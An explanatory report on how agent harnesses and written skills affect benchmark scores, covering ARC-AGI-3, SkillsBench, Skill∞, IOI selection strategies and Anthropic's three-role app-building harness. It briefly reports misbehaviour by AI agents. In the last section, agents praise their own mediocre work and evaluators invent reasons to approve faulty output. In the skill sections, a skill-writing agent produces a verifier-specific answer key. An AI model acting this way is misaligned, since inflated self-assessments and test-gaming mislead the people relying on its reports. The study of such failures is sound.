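The game-specific agent came from Rodionov's earlier work on ARC-AGI-3. It sorts the records by level and attempt, requires the model to keep written notes on how the game works, and has a script that restarts the level after a loss. It contains no extra rules or solutions. The general agent was given a description of levels and attempts and was allowed to reorganise its records, so it could have built the same aids. But it scored 7 to 19 points lower, even with the stop-and-report instruction.

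To isolate one part of that gap, Rodionov moved a single rule from text into code. The description already told the agent to use the reset action after losing, and to avoid it otherwise because every reset counts as an action. In the new version, the prompt forbade the agent to reset. It had to report the loss, and the control script then reset the level and let it continue. This recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap to the game-specific agent. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, for example, the calculation is

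(45.92 − 34.86) / (53.19 − 34.86) ≈ 0.60

The change gave the agent no new facts about the games, so knowledge of the games can't explain the gain. The rule may not explain all of it either, because the change also made the agent hand over control after every loss, when it received another reminder of its goal. For GPT-5.5, cost roughly tripled at high effort and more than doubled at extra high effort, which suggests that the agent kept playing for much longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, cost rose by only 5% to 11%. Testing a version where the script pauses the agent after each loss but leaves the reset to the model would show how much of the gain came from the pause.

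Using a better model raised the score more than specialising the agent did. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 89.6% in the standard agent, at about a quarter of the cost of GPT-5.5 in the game-specific agent, which scored 71.1%. The game-specific agent's advantage over the standard one also fell from 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest. But the strongest had only 10 points left to gain, and specialisation supplied most of them, so the smaller gap is poor evidence that the specialised parts are becoming useless.

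Rodionov used only the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easier than the private ones. A harness developed on public games may not work as well on others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes harnesses that researchers hired by the ARC Prize Foundation designed around three games and then tried on others. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Rodionov's game-specific agent is broader than that harness, because its parts concern levels, attempts and resets, which every game has. It is unknown whether its full advantage would carry over to the private games.

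### Practice that made the agent worse

Rodionov also tested whether experience helps. In AGI Maze, the agent either entered the scored labyrinth directly or first played seven practice labyrinths in the same session. The practice labyrinths are also called tutorials, but they give the agent practice with the mechanics, not a worked example to copy. The agent could see their maps but not the map of the scored labyrinth.

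| Model and effort | Standard agent: without → with practice | Stop-and-report: without → with practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3% → 58.4% | 66.7% → 58.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 60.4% → 62.6% | 63.3% → 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 69.4% → 68.0% | 71.9% → 73.3% |

Practice made GPT-5.5 worse in every case, helped GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, and had small, mixed effects at maximum effort. It also raised the total cost by 54% to more than 260%, since the agent had to play eight labyrinths instead of one.

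The experiment doesn't show why practice hurt performance. Chase said in 2024 that long prompts distracted models, and the record of seven earlier labyrinths may have done the same here. Practising with a visible map may also have encouraged habits that don't suit a hidden one. Either way, adding old cases to an agent's prompt won't necessarily improve its decisions, even if the cases are relevant.

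### General harness settings that looked like missing ability

Newer general agents score at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The general part of the harness caused some of the earlier low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

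ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump on private games. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between calls. The better run used a lower effort setting and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. None of these settings is specific to games. A developer who had seen only the lower score might have built a game-specific planner without realizing that the problem was memory.

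Other large gains are harder to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The lower score matches the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for the model without NVIDIA's system, but the 100% is for the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a harness that also scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. The 70-point difference therefore reflects both a different harness and easier games.

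### Having information and using it

Shi and Zhang's conclusion about knowledge is compatible with Rodionov's conclusion about how agents use it, because their experiments removed different things. Shi and Zhang ran the general simulation agent without its worked examples in one condition, so they could measure how much the examples helped. Rodionov gave all the game-playing agents the same description, so differences between them had to come from how they worked or how much computation they used.

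| Change | New facts for the agent? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials available on FoamBench | Yes | 89 → 102 cases of 110 |
| Tutorials required instead of optional | No | 102 → 106 cases of 110 |
| Instructions to start from a tutorial (Xiao and colleagues) | No | 4 → 9 completed runs of 9 |
| Resets moved into code | No | +2.4 to +11.1 points |
| Practice labyrinths | Yes | −8.5 to +2.4 points |

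How much information helps seems to depend on how directly it applies. A FoamBench tutorial is a working project that needs a few edits, and Opus 4.6 usually opened the right one when doing so was optional. A practice labyrinth offers general experience that the model has to adapt. Even a close example can mislead. One of the failures Shi and Zhang list is that their agent trusted the tutorial too much, copying every setting and missing a condition implied by the request.

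If the kitchenware shop's agent has the wedding rule but doesn't follow it, these results suggest trying a firmer instruction before writing any code. The instruction could, for example, require the agent to look up the wedding date before it proposes a refund. Rodionov's reset rule suits code because, like the shop's block on unapproved refunds, it is short and stable, and a script can detect exactly when it applies. Neither study gives a reason to fix the rest of the plan in advance.

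Even a small rule in code restricts what an agent can do. A capable player might see that an attempt is hopeless and restart early to save actions, which the script doesn't allow. Rodionov points out this possibility but didn't test it. His script added 11 points with the weakest configuration and only 2 with the strongest, so a later model might do better without it. As its models improved, Anthropic has removed components from its own harness to check whether they still helped.

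## Written procedures: from experts and from the model itself

The simulation and game agents always received their instructions because the researchers put them in the prompt, whereas an agent that relies on skills has to decide to open them.

### How an agent finds a skill

At first the model has only each skill's name and description. If it makes a tool call to request a skill, the harness adds that skill's instructions to the prompt.

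In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents opened a skill supplied with their task. Codex with GPT-5.5 did so in 99% of runs and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90% of runs with Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, but in only 54% with OpenHands, an open-source harness.

Difficulty finding the skill probably held Gemini back in OpenHands, though Li and colleagues conclude that this is usually not what limits agents. Gemini succeeded in 69% of the runs in which it opened a skill. The published counts imply that it succeeded in about 34% of the other runs, the same as its score with no skills installed.

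*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household planning task on which an agent failed every time despite having a skill with correct instructions. The agent didn't open the skill, and it wrote its plans in a format that the verifier rejected. After only the skill's description was rewritten, the agent opened the skill in all five attempts and passed them all. However, the new description named the benchmark task, so it may not help an agent recognise a similar job elsewhere.

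### Expert procedures on 87 tasks

SkillsBench contains 87 tasks in eight domains, such as estimating flood risk from river records, filling in a court form and detecting a network intrusion. Li and colleagues chose the tasks from 400 submissions by 142 contributors, and estimate that a specialist would need more than an hour for all but six. Each task comes with its data, a reference solution, a verifier and one or more skills written by people.

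Each skill had to cover a class of tasks. Reviewers rejected any skill that contained a task's file names, constants or expected answers, and the task instructions never said which skill to use.

Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of model and harness. Each pair attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pair improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands reached the highest rate, 67.3%, up from 51.5% without the skills. These rates include partial credit on some tasks, but the average increase is almost the same when only complete passes count, from 31.3% to 47.7%.

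All the harnesses were general and stayed the same in both conditions. The gain is therefore evidence that written domain knowledge helps a general agent, but it doesn't support building a bespoke harness. It also doesn't show that the knowledge has to come as a skill, because no agent received the same facts in another form.

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
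|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | +28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | +24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | +18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | +15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | +14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | +12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | +11.6 | 19% |
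| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | +9.7 | 18% |

The last column divides each gain by the failure rate without skills. Finance ties with mathematics for the lowest value there because agents failed so many finance tasks without skills.

### Is the gain largest where training data is thin?

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in domains whose specialised procedures are rare in training data, and least in domains like software and mathematics that models already know well. They didn't measure training data, so this is a guess about the cause.

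Across the eight domains, agents' scores without skills had almost no correlation with how much they gained from skills (about −0.15). If this explanation were right, the domains that gained most would have had the lowest scores without skills. But natural science had the largest gain and the second-highest score without skills, while finance had the lowest score and a middling gain. This is only a rough test, because the score without skills also depends on how hard the tasks are.

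Domain averages also depend on a few tasks. Two of the seven cybersecurity tasks gained 81.5 and 59.3 points, which add up to more than the total gain across all seven, so the other five must have got slightly worse on average. One software task, about replaying a language model's cache, rose from 1.9% to 94.4% and accounted for half of software engineering's gain. A different choice of tasks could easily have changed the order of the table.

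The flood-risk task suggests another explanation, that the models may have known the right method but not realised that the task called for it. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the log-Pearson type III distribution and gave the function calls for it. This distribution is the US Geological Survey's standard method, so the models could have known it already. Asking each model directly for the agency's method would have shown whether it did.

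The ten tasks with the largest gains fit this explanation fairly well. Li and colleagues found that the skills for these tasks contained working scripts with sensible default settings, the right data source and its quirks, and the exact file format that the verifier required. A capable agent may lack such details in any domain, even if it has read a lot of general material on the subject.

### Why the average gain may be too high

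Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the acceptance criteria excluded tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. These filters are reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but they bias the average gain upward as an estimate for ordinary work. Suppose skills add 17 points on half of a company's tasks and nothing on the rest. The average gain across all its tasks is 8.5 points, but a benchmark that keeps only the first half would show 17.

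Li and colleagues also rated the skills in their benchmark higher for quality than publicly available ones, at an average of 10.1 out of 12 against 6.2, and they call the benchmark an optimistic case. A company that installs a skill from a public marketplace should therefore expect a gain of less than 16.6 points.

### Tasks on which expert skills hurt

Agents did worse with expert skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared records of runs with and without the skills and found three patterns. Some skills led the agent to use a more complex method than the task needed, as in a cruise-control task where a sophisticated optimisation replaced a simpler solution. Others steered it away from a good approach the model would have chosen by itself. A third group committed it to a tool it couldn't debug.

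These explanations are plausible, but the losses are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and some losses amount to only one. If skills made no difference on a few dozen tasks, chance alone would produce small losses on about half of them.

The length of the instructions may matter more. The 22 tasks with the shortest skills gained 19.0 points on average, while the five with the longest gained 0.7. But the tasks differed, and nobody reran one with a shortened version of its skill, so length may not be the cause.

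### Skills that models write before trying the task

If experts' written procedures help this much, an obvious shortcut is to have the model write them. Li and colleagues tested this in two sessions. In the first, a model read the task and its files and wrote a skill, but was told not to solve the task. In the second, the same model started fresh and attempted the task with that skill instead of the experts'.

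| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with the self-written skills than with none. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined logs from tasks with especially large gaps.

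With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs checked showed no sign that the agent had noticed the self-written skill. With Claude Code, the skill-writing and task-solving sessions shared one run, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. In one case, the agent writing the skill had produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

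When agents did use a skill, they could repeat its mistakes. One skill gave millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan, so the agent's answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert skill included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's developers later changed the verifier to also accept the answer based on millimetres, which makes the example weaker evidence.

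The clearest success, on a web-page repair task, is also unconvincing. The writer of the skill had access to the graded environment, and the skill named the faulty components and listed every element the verifier would check. It gave the answers for that page and was no use for any other.

These findings explain only part of the loss. An unread skill can't help, but it shouldn't lower Codex's score by 11 points either. Missing runs could account for three of those points at most. The logs also came from tasks chosen for their extreme results, so they may not be typical.

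Other tests found much less harm. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the tasks. The model scored 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% with none. Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of 2.1 points for Opus 4.6 from an earlier version of SkillsBench. The harm varies with the setup, but writing a skill first did not bring a large benefit in any of these tests.

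Giving the writer better sources doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, using five different methods. The same agent then used the skills on 187 tasks, with up to three attempts at each. Without a skill, it solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. Averaged over the six models, skills from four of the five methods lowered both figures, and skills from the best method raised them to 14.4% and 25.0%.

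Useful skills for these tasks did exist. Before accepting a task, the researchers had a model write a reference skill and revise it after seeing test results. If an agent still failed with that skill, they sent the task back for changes. The five methods, however, had to write their skills without seeing those tests.

### Revising a skill after seeing results

*Skill∞*, published in October 2026, describes an agent that revises skills in response to results. It starts from a skill that identifies the task and gives only generic advice, such as reading the instructions and checking the output. The agent then repeats six steps:

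1. It reads the history of earlier versions, with their scores and reviews.
2. It requests practice runs, in which a separate agent attempts a practice task with the current skill, and reads the records to find out why attempts failed.
3. It writes one or two revised versions. With each, it notes the failure it saw, the change it made, the effect it expects and a result that would prove it wrong.
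4. It has the software score each version on a validation set, a set of tasks for comparing versions.
5. It sends each version to a reviewer, a fresh session that can't see the writer's reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing important, that agents never opened or that nobody could use as written.
6. It picks the version to build on, or stops. It may write at most four revised versions of each skill.

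One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. During practice, the agent exported all 60 individual parts correctly but got a combined file wrong. The writing agent concluded that this happened because the practice agent had assigned nested parts to the wrong groups and left out some changes of position. It added an export script to the skill, along with rules for grouping parts and handling changes of position. An agent with the starting skill had failed every test attempt, while one with the revised skill passed all five.

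The six steps are themselves written as a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the meta-skill. The agent can revise it by the same procedure. The score of a meta-skill is the average improvement in the skills it produces:

meta-skill score = average of *S*(final skill) − *S*(starting skill)

Here *S* is a skill's score on its validation tasks, and the average covers several skills from different domains. While revising its own procedure, the agent noticed that it had been accepting new versions that scored no better than the old ones and still had the same fault. It added a rule to accept a tie only if the practice run shows progress on the fault. It later accepted 54% of ties, compared with 83% under the original procedure.

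The scores below are for GPT-6 Luna in Codex, averaged over five attempts at each task.

| Domain | No skill | Expert skills | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (14 tasks) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
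| Media and content production (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All 83 tasks | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Without the revised meta-skill, the overall score was 55.9%, about the same as with expert skills. The lead over experts therefore depends on the agent's improvements to its own procedure. Tao and colleagues found similar leads with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%), and in another harness, OpenCode (56.9% against 53.3%).

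Skill∞'s overall lead of 4.3 points combines large differences in both directions. The five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 of those points. In cybersecurity, natural science and finance, the expert skills were 10 to 17 points better, and in finance Skill∞ did slightly worse than no skill at all. Skill∞ passed 29.2% of attempts on tasks that the unaided agent couldn't solve but passed at least 40% of the time with expert skills. It passed 30.5% on tasks that the agent couldn't solve either unaided or with expert skills. Practice evidently didn't uncover everything the experts knew, but it did uncover some things they hadn't written down.

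### Did it practise on the test?

The practice tasks used in Skill∞ closely resembled its test tasks. They come from Zhang and colleagues, who made a variant of each SkillsBench task for their own system, SkillEvolver. A variant has different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, but keeps the form of the tests and the shape of the expected output. Each skill was therefore developed through practice on a variant of the one task it would later be tested on.

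Tao and colleagues don't say what the validation set contains. If it overlapped with the final test, picking the version with the best validation score would inflate the test result.

The writing agent could also read the practice tasks' tests, the verifier's messages and the reference solutions. In the 3D example, it got the rule for assigning parts to groups from the program that had generated the correct answers. The experts had no such help, because the SkillsBench rules required them to write their skills independently of the tasks. The 4.3-point lead therefore doesn't show that a model writes better procedures than an expert with the same information. A fair comparison would also let the experts see the practice failures and reference solutions and revise their skills.

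The comparison with other automatic methods is fairer, and it shows how much such results depend on the setup. Zhang and colleagues reported that SkillEvolver scored 56.9% with Opus 4.6, against 43.6% for expert skills. When Tao and colleagues ran it with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 54.5%, 2 points below the expert skills.

The kitchenware shop could use past refund requests, along with the staff's decisions, as practice tasks. An agent that sent the couple's money to the guest would fail the task, read the correct decision and perhaps work out the wedding rule. The rule would still come from the staff, but through their decisions instead of a written policy.

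### Whether learned procedures transfer to new tasks

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer to tasks that differ more from the practice tasks. It has 180 tasks in 30 families. All the tasks in a family depend on the same procedure, such as making the key columns of two tables match before joining them.

The agent first attempts three learning tasks from the same family. After each attempt, a separate model call reads a condensed record of it and the verifier's feedback, and may write or revise a skill. The skills are then fixed, and the agent attempts three harder tasks. One hides the need for the procedure in a broader request, another includes a shortcut that passes superficial checks, and the third requires several skills together.

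Without skills, ten models, the newest of them Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved an average of 34.7% of the harder tasks. The table shows how much each source of help changed that average.

| What the agent had | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Skill written before any attempt | −2.6 |
| Skill written after the first attempt, revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Skill written after the first attempt, revised after every attempt | +0.4 |
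| Expert skill, never revised | −2.4 |
| Expert skill, revised after failures | −0.7 |
| Expert skill, revised after every attempt | +0.8 |
| Condensed records of earlier attempts, no skill | +2.9 |

Each model attempted 90 harder tasks, so one task is worth 1.1 points, and both gains from skills are smaller than 1.1 points. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the expert skills to see whether experience would fill them, so these skills aren't comparable to those in SkillsBench.

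What the agents learned applied mostly to tasks they had already seen. With skills written after the first attempt and revised after failures, their success rate on a second try at the learning tasks was 4.0 points higher than it had been without skills. On new, harder tasks, the same skills lowered their success rate by 2.6 points. Opus 4.6 is the clearest example, gaining 10.0 points on the old tasks and losing 5.6 on the new ones.

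In SkillEvolBench, past records helped more than the skills that models wrote from them. Lei and colleagues conclude that models discard useful details when they turn an experience into a procedure. Requiring models to save extra scripts and reference files made the skill libraries larger, but the average score on new tasks stayed the same or fell. In Rodionov's mazes, by contrast, a record of practice games made GPT-5.5 perform worse. The records in SkillEvolBench may have helped because they were condensed and came from the same family of tasks.

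One of SkillEvolver's failures shows how a learned procedure can go wrong. The practice task was a medical intake form, and the model learned to fill in only the fields that the patient's description mentioned. The test was a California small-claims court form, which requires ticking "no" for several matters that the description leaves out. The agent completed the court form in all four attempts without a skill but failed all five with the learned one, although it then got 43 of the 47 checked items right. A second round of practice on the medical form only reinforced the rule.

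No single form could have shown the model that this rule was specific to medical forms. The shop's agent would have the same problem if it practised only on ordinary returns. It would learn to count thirty days from delivery, which was correct in every case it had seen, and would then refuse the mixer return more confidently than before. Zhang and colleagues propose practising on several kinds of task at once, but they didn't test this.

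So learned skills produced large gains when the test closely resembled the practice, and almost none when Lei and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks different. Similarity may not be the only reason for this gap. SkillEvolver and Skill∞ also test each new version of a skill before accepting it, while SkillEvolBench's skill writer works without these trials, and Skill∞ used a newer model. Running Skill∞ on SkillEvolBench's tasks would show how much the trials and the newer model help.

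### A general agent that builds its own components

A general agent, not an engineer, wrote the purpose-built export script for 3D scenes after watching another agent fail. Newell and colleagues had hoped for something similar when they expected GPS to discover special methods for each subject. Models already do this for formal problems by writing planning heuristics.

Chase argued in 2024 that developers should build domain-specific components because tasks need them. If an agent can build these components, a task may still need them, but a developer won't have to design each one. *Skill∞* gives good evidence that agents can do this for one common type of task, in which the task recurs in much the same form, a verifier can score the result, and someone has supplied correct answers to practise on. SkillEvolBench gives evidence that they often can't when the next task looks different.

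When a model writes its own procedure, people still do much of the work. They have to choose practice tasks, write tests and decide what counts as a correct answer, which for some jobs is harder than writing the procedure themselves. The refunds manager could explain the wedding rule in one sentence, so building a set of scored refund cases for an agent to rediscover it would waste time. For a 3D file format with dozens of small requirements, however, a test that compares files may be much easier to write than complete instructions.

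Building a component also has to be worth the cost. Zhang and colleagues spent an average of $3.92 per task on their learned skills. Skill∞ used about 8.7 million input tokens for each skill, most of them repeated text the provider had already processed. An agent with a SkillEvolver skill used 19% fewer tokens and finished 24% sooner than one without. However, the two worked on different versions of the tasks, so the true saving is uncertain. A company would have to repeat a job, perhaps every day, to recover the cost of building a skill for it.

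A skill does have an advantage over a method that a model learns in training, because a person can read it and delete a bad rule. Tao and colleagues recommend checking both what a learned skill does and when it applies, since an agent may open it and run its scripts without asking anyone. Someone at the shop who read the skill could catch a rule that always counts from delivery. They could also find choices that nobody authorised. For example, the skill might contain a rule for cancelled weddings even if no past case covers one, and the manager should decide whether to keep it.

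A high practice score is not enough to approve such a skill, because the agent may have written an answer key like the one for the web-page repair. The shop would need to test the skill on past refunds the agent had never seen, including at least one for a wedding gift.

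## The same component tested on successive models

A component that helps one model may add little to the next. In the kitchenware shop's invented figures, the workflow added 12 points with the older model and 2 with the newer one. This has also happened in practice in programming contests, software development and mathematics, where developers built special parts around an early model and later models worked without some of them.

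These histories rarely include all four scores in the shop's table. Developers tend to report the old model with the component and the new model without it, so readers can't tell how much the component would add to the new model.

### o1-ioi's strategy for a programming contest

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks with their own points, so a program that is too slow for large inputs can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

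OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its model o1 with extra training on programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy its engineers designed around the model:

1. The engineers made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out the others.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote generators of random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The software kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
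4. The software ran every program on 256 such inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
5. It ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the weights on earlier olympiads.
6. It submitted programs from the best clusters, starting with the hardest subtasks. Once it had solved a subtask, it threw out programs for harder versions that disagreed with the solution.

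The clusters stop hundreds of copies of one wrong idea from using up the 50 submissions.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty random choices from the same programs would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points with the model held constant. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold medal line. Good programs were already in the pile, and the strategy recovered only a little over a quarter of the points that random selection missed.

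The specially trained model had a rating of 1807 on Codeforces, a contest website that rates its competitors. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2214. This simple filter therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points that selection added. A general coding agent can apply the filter itself by running the public tests before it answers.

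### o3's simpler rule

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, its next reasoning model, this time presenting each problem whole. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points without clustering or a learned ranking.

o3 had also taken over some of the checking. It would sometimes write a second program that solved the problem slowly by trying every possibility, run both programs on small random inputs and compare the answers. OpenAI's engineers did not design this check. o3 developed it during reinforcement learning. It resembles o1-ioi's use of generated tests but gives better information, because a slow program of this kind is usually right, while a cluster shows only that several programs agree.

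OpenAI concluded that o3's own methods had removed the need for the hand-designed ones. They weren't needed to win a gold medal, but the comparison doesn't show how much o1-ioi's strategy would have added to o3. OpenAI reported no score for o3 with that strategy or with random selection. o3 also had much more training, including fresher data, though OpenAI says the training data ended before the contest and a search found none of the contest problems in it. The 183-point rise reflects all these changes together.

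o3 won the medal by sampling 1,024 programs and choosing 50. People still designed this procedure, although it is much shorter than the old one.

### The strategy on other models

A similar strategy helped a different model far more. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. GenCluster uses subtasks, generated tests and clusters much as o1-ioi did, and adds a tournament in which the model compares programs from different clusters two at a time. The software first submits programs from the clusters that win most often.

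The table shows scores on the 2025 olympiad for different ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask. The gold medal cutoff was 438.3.

| How the software chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

GenCluster scored 147 points more than random selection. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning scored lower than random selection. OpenAI used nearly the same rule for o3, where it may have been good enough only because so many of o3's programs were good.

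Clustering alone contributed little, since picking the largest clusters was no better than picking at random. Most of the gain appeared when the model judged the programs in the tournament, though Samadi and colleagues didn't test a tournament without clusters. They ran the full system once, on the same six problems they used to compare methods, so its 8-point margin over the gold line might disappear in another test. The 147-point gain is much less likely to be luck. The full system also used a lot of compute, about 14.6 billion tokens for six problems, with half of the tokens going to the tournament.

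Before the end of the year, a general model beat that score with a simple rule for choosing which programs to submit. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 492 points on the 2025 olympiad for a model called Speciale, which was not trained specifically for the contest. DeepSeek sampled 500 programs per problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests, ran too long or came with a statement that the model could not solve the problem. It then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

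OpenAI also dropped its contest-specific model in 2025. The Decoder reported that it came sixth in the olympiad with a group of general models. Its models solved all twelve problems at that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying they used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". One of the models chose which answers to submit, a job that the clusters and rankings had done in 2024.

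The best counterexample is NVIDIA's GenCorrect, a five-round loop that Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that differ from one another and adds their official scores to the next prompt. Their larger model, Ultra-CC, averaged 304 points on the 2025 olympiad with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds.

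The larger model also gained more from the loop. Between the first round and the fifth, Ultra-CC improved by 158 points and the much smaller Nano-CC by 108. Ficek and colleagues suggest that Ultra-CC starts from a better pool of programs and makes better use of the feedback. The models differ in their training as well as their size, but the result is a reason not to assume that stronger models always need a component less.

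For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues added a ranking stage similar to o1-ioi's. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the software ran them on generated inputs and submitted the ten that ranked highest. The system competed under the contest's time and submission limits and scored 535.4, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. But five later runs of the standard loop averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The best of these scored higher than the system with the ranking stage, so that stage may have added nothing.

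### Perfect scores from a general coding agent

By October 2026 the best general models no longer needed any of this. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on three years of olympiad problems inside OpenCode, a general coding agent. The agent can compile programs and write its own tests, but it can't see official scores and gets one final submission per problem. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%, including on the 2026 problems, which the organisers released after the models were trained.

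No component can raise a score of 100%, so o1-ioi's strategy cannot improve these two models' results in these contests. The agent still writes, tests and corrects a program, which are the useful parts of the older designs, but the model now determines when to do each.

Selection still has room to help cheaper models that often fail. GPT-6 Luna scored 55.56% at an average cost of $0.20 per test, compared with $5.31 for Gemini 4 Argon. For the price of one Argon attempt, a developer could run Luna 26 times and use something like GenCluster to choose among the answers, though whether that would beat Argon is unknown. A component that doesn't improve frontier models can still be worth buying for a company that can't afford those models or has to run its own.

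### Three roles for building an application

Contest problems are short and a computer can score the answers, but building a whole application takes hours and part of the result is a matter of taste. *Harness design for long-running application development*, which an engineer at Anthropic published in March 2026, describes building a harness for this work and then removing parts of it.

The engineer had repeatedly seen models lose track of what they were doing on long tasks. Some also began wrapping up early as they neared their perceived context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Agents also praised their own work when it was plainly mediocre. The harness therefore split the work among three agents with separate prompts.

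The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It was prompted to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would spread through everything built on it.

The generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished. For the level editor of a game-making program, the agreement had 27 criteria.

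The evaluator then opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded the result. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again. The evaluator needed a lot of human work. Early versions found real faults, then generated reasons to approve the application anyway. Several times, the engineer read the logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt.

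To test the design, the engineer asked for a program for making retro video games, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model in both setups. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* gives the times and costs:

| Setup | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Editors appeared to work, but the game ignored all input |
| Three-role harness | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game, with some faults in the physics and level design |

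The harness produced a much better program but cost 22 times as much. A fair test of the three roles would give the single agent a similar budget, perhaps with an instruction to play the game before finishing. The engineer ran the comparison to explore a design and didn't report repeated trials. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) discuss the same experiments in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. They present the game maker as an expensive experiment and don't recommend the harness as an efficient default.

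### Which parts Anthropic removed

The engineer removed the context reset first. An earlier harness had cleared the model's context between sessions and started a fresh agent with written notes, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong context anxiety. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so the engineer ran it in one continuous session and had the software condense the history when necessary.

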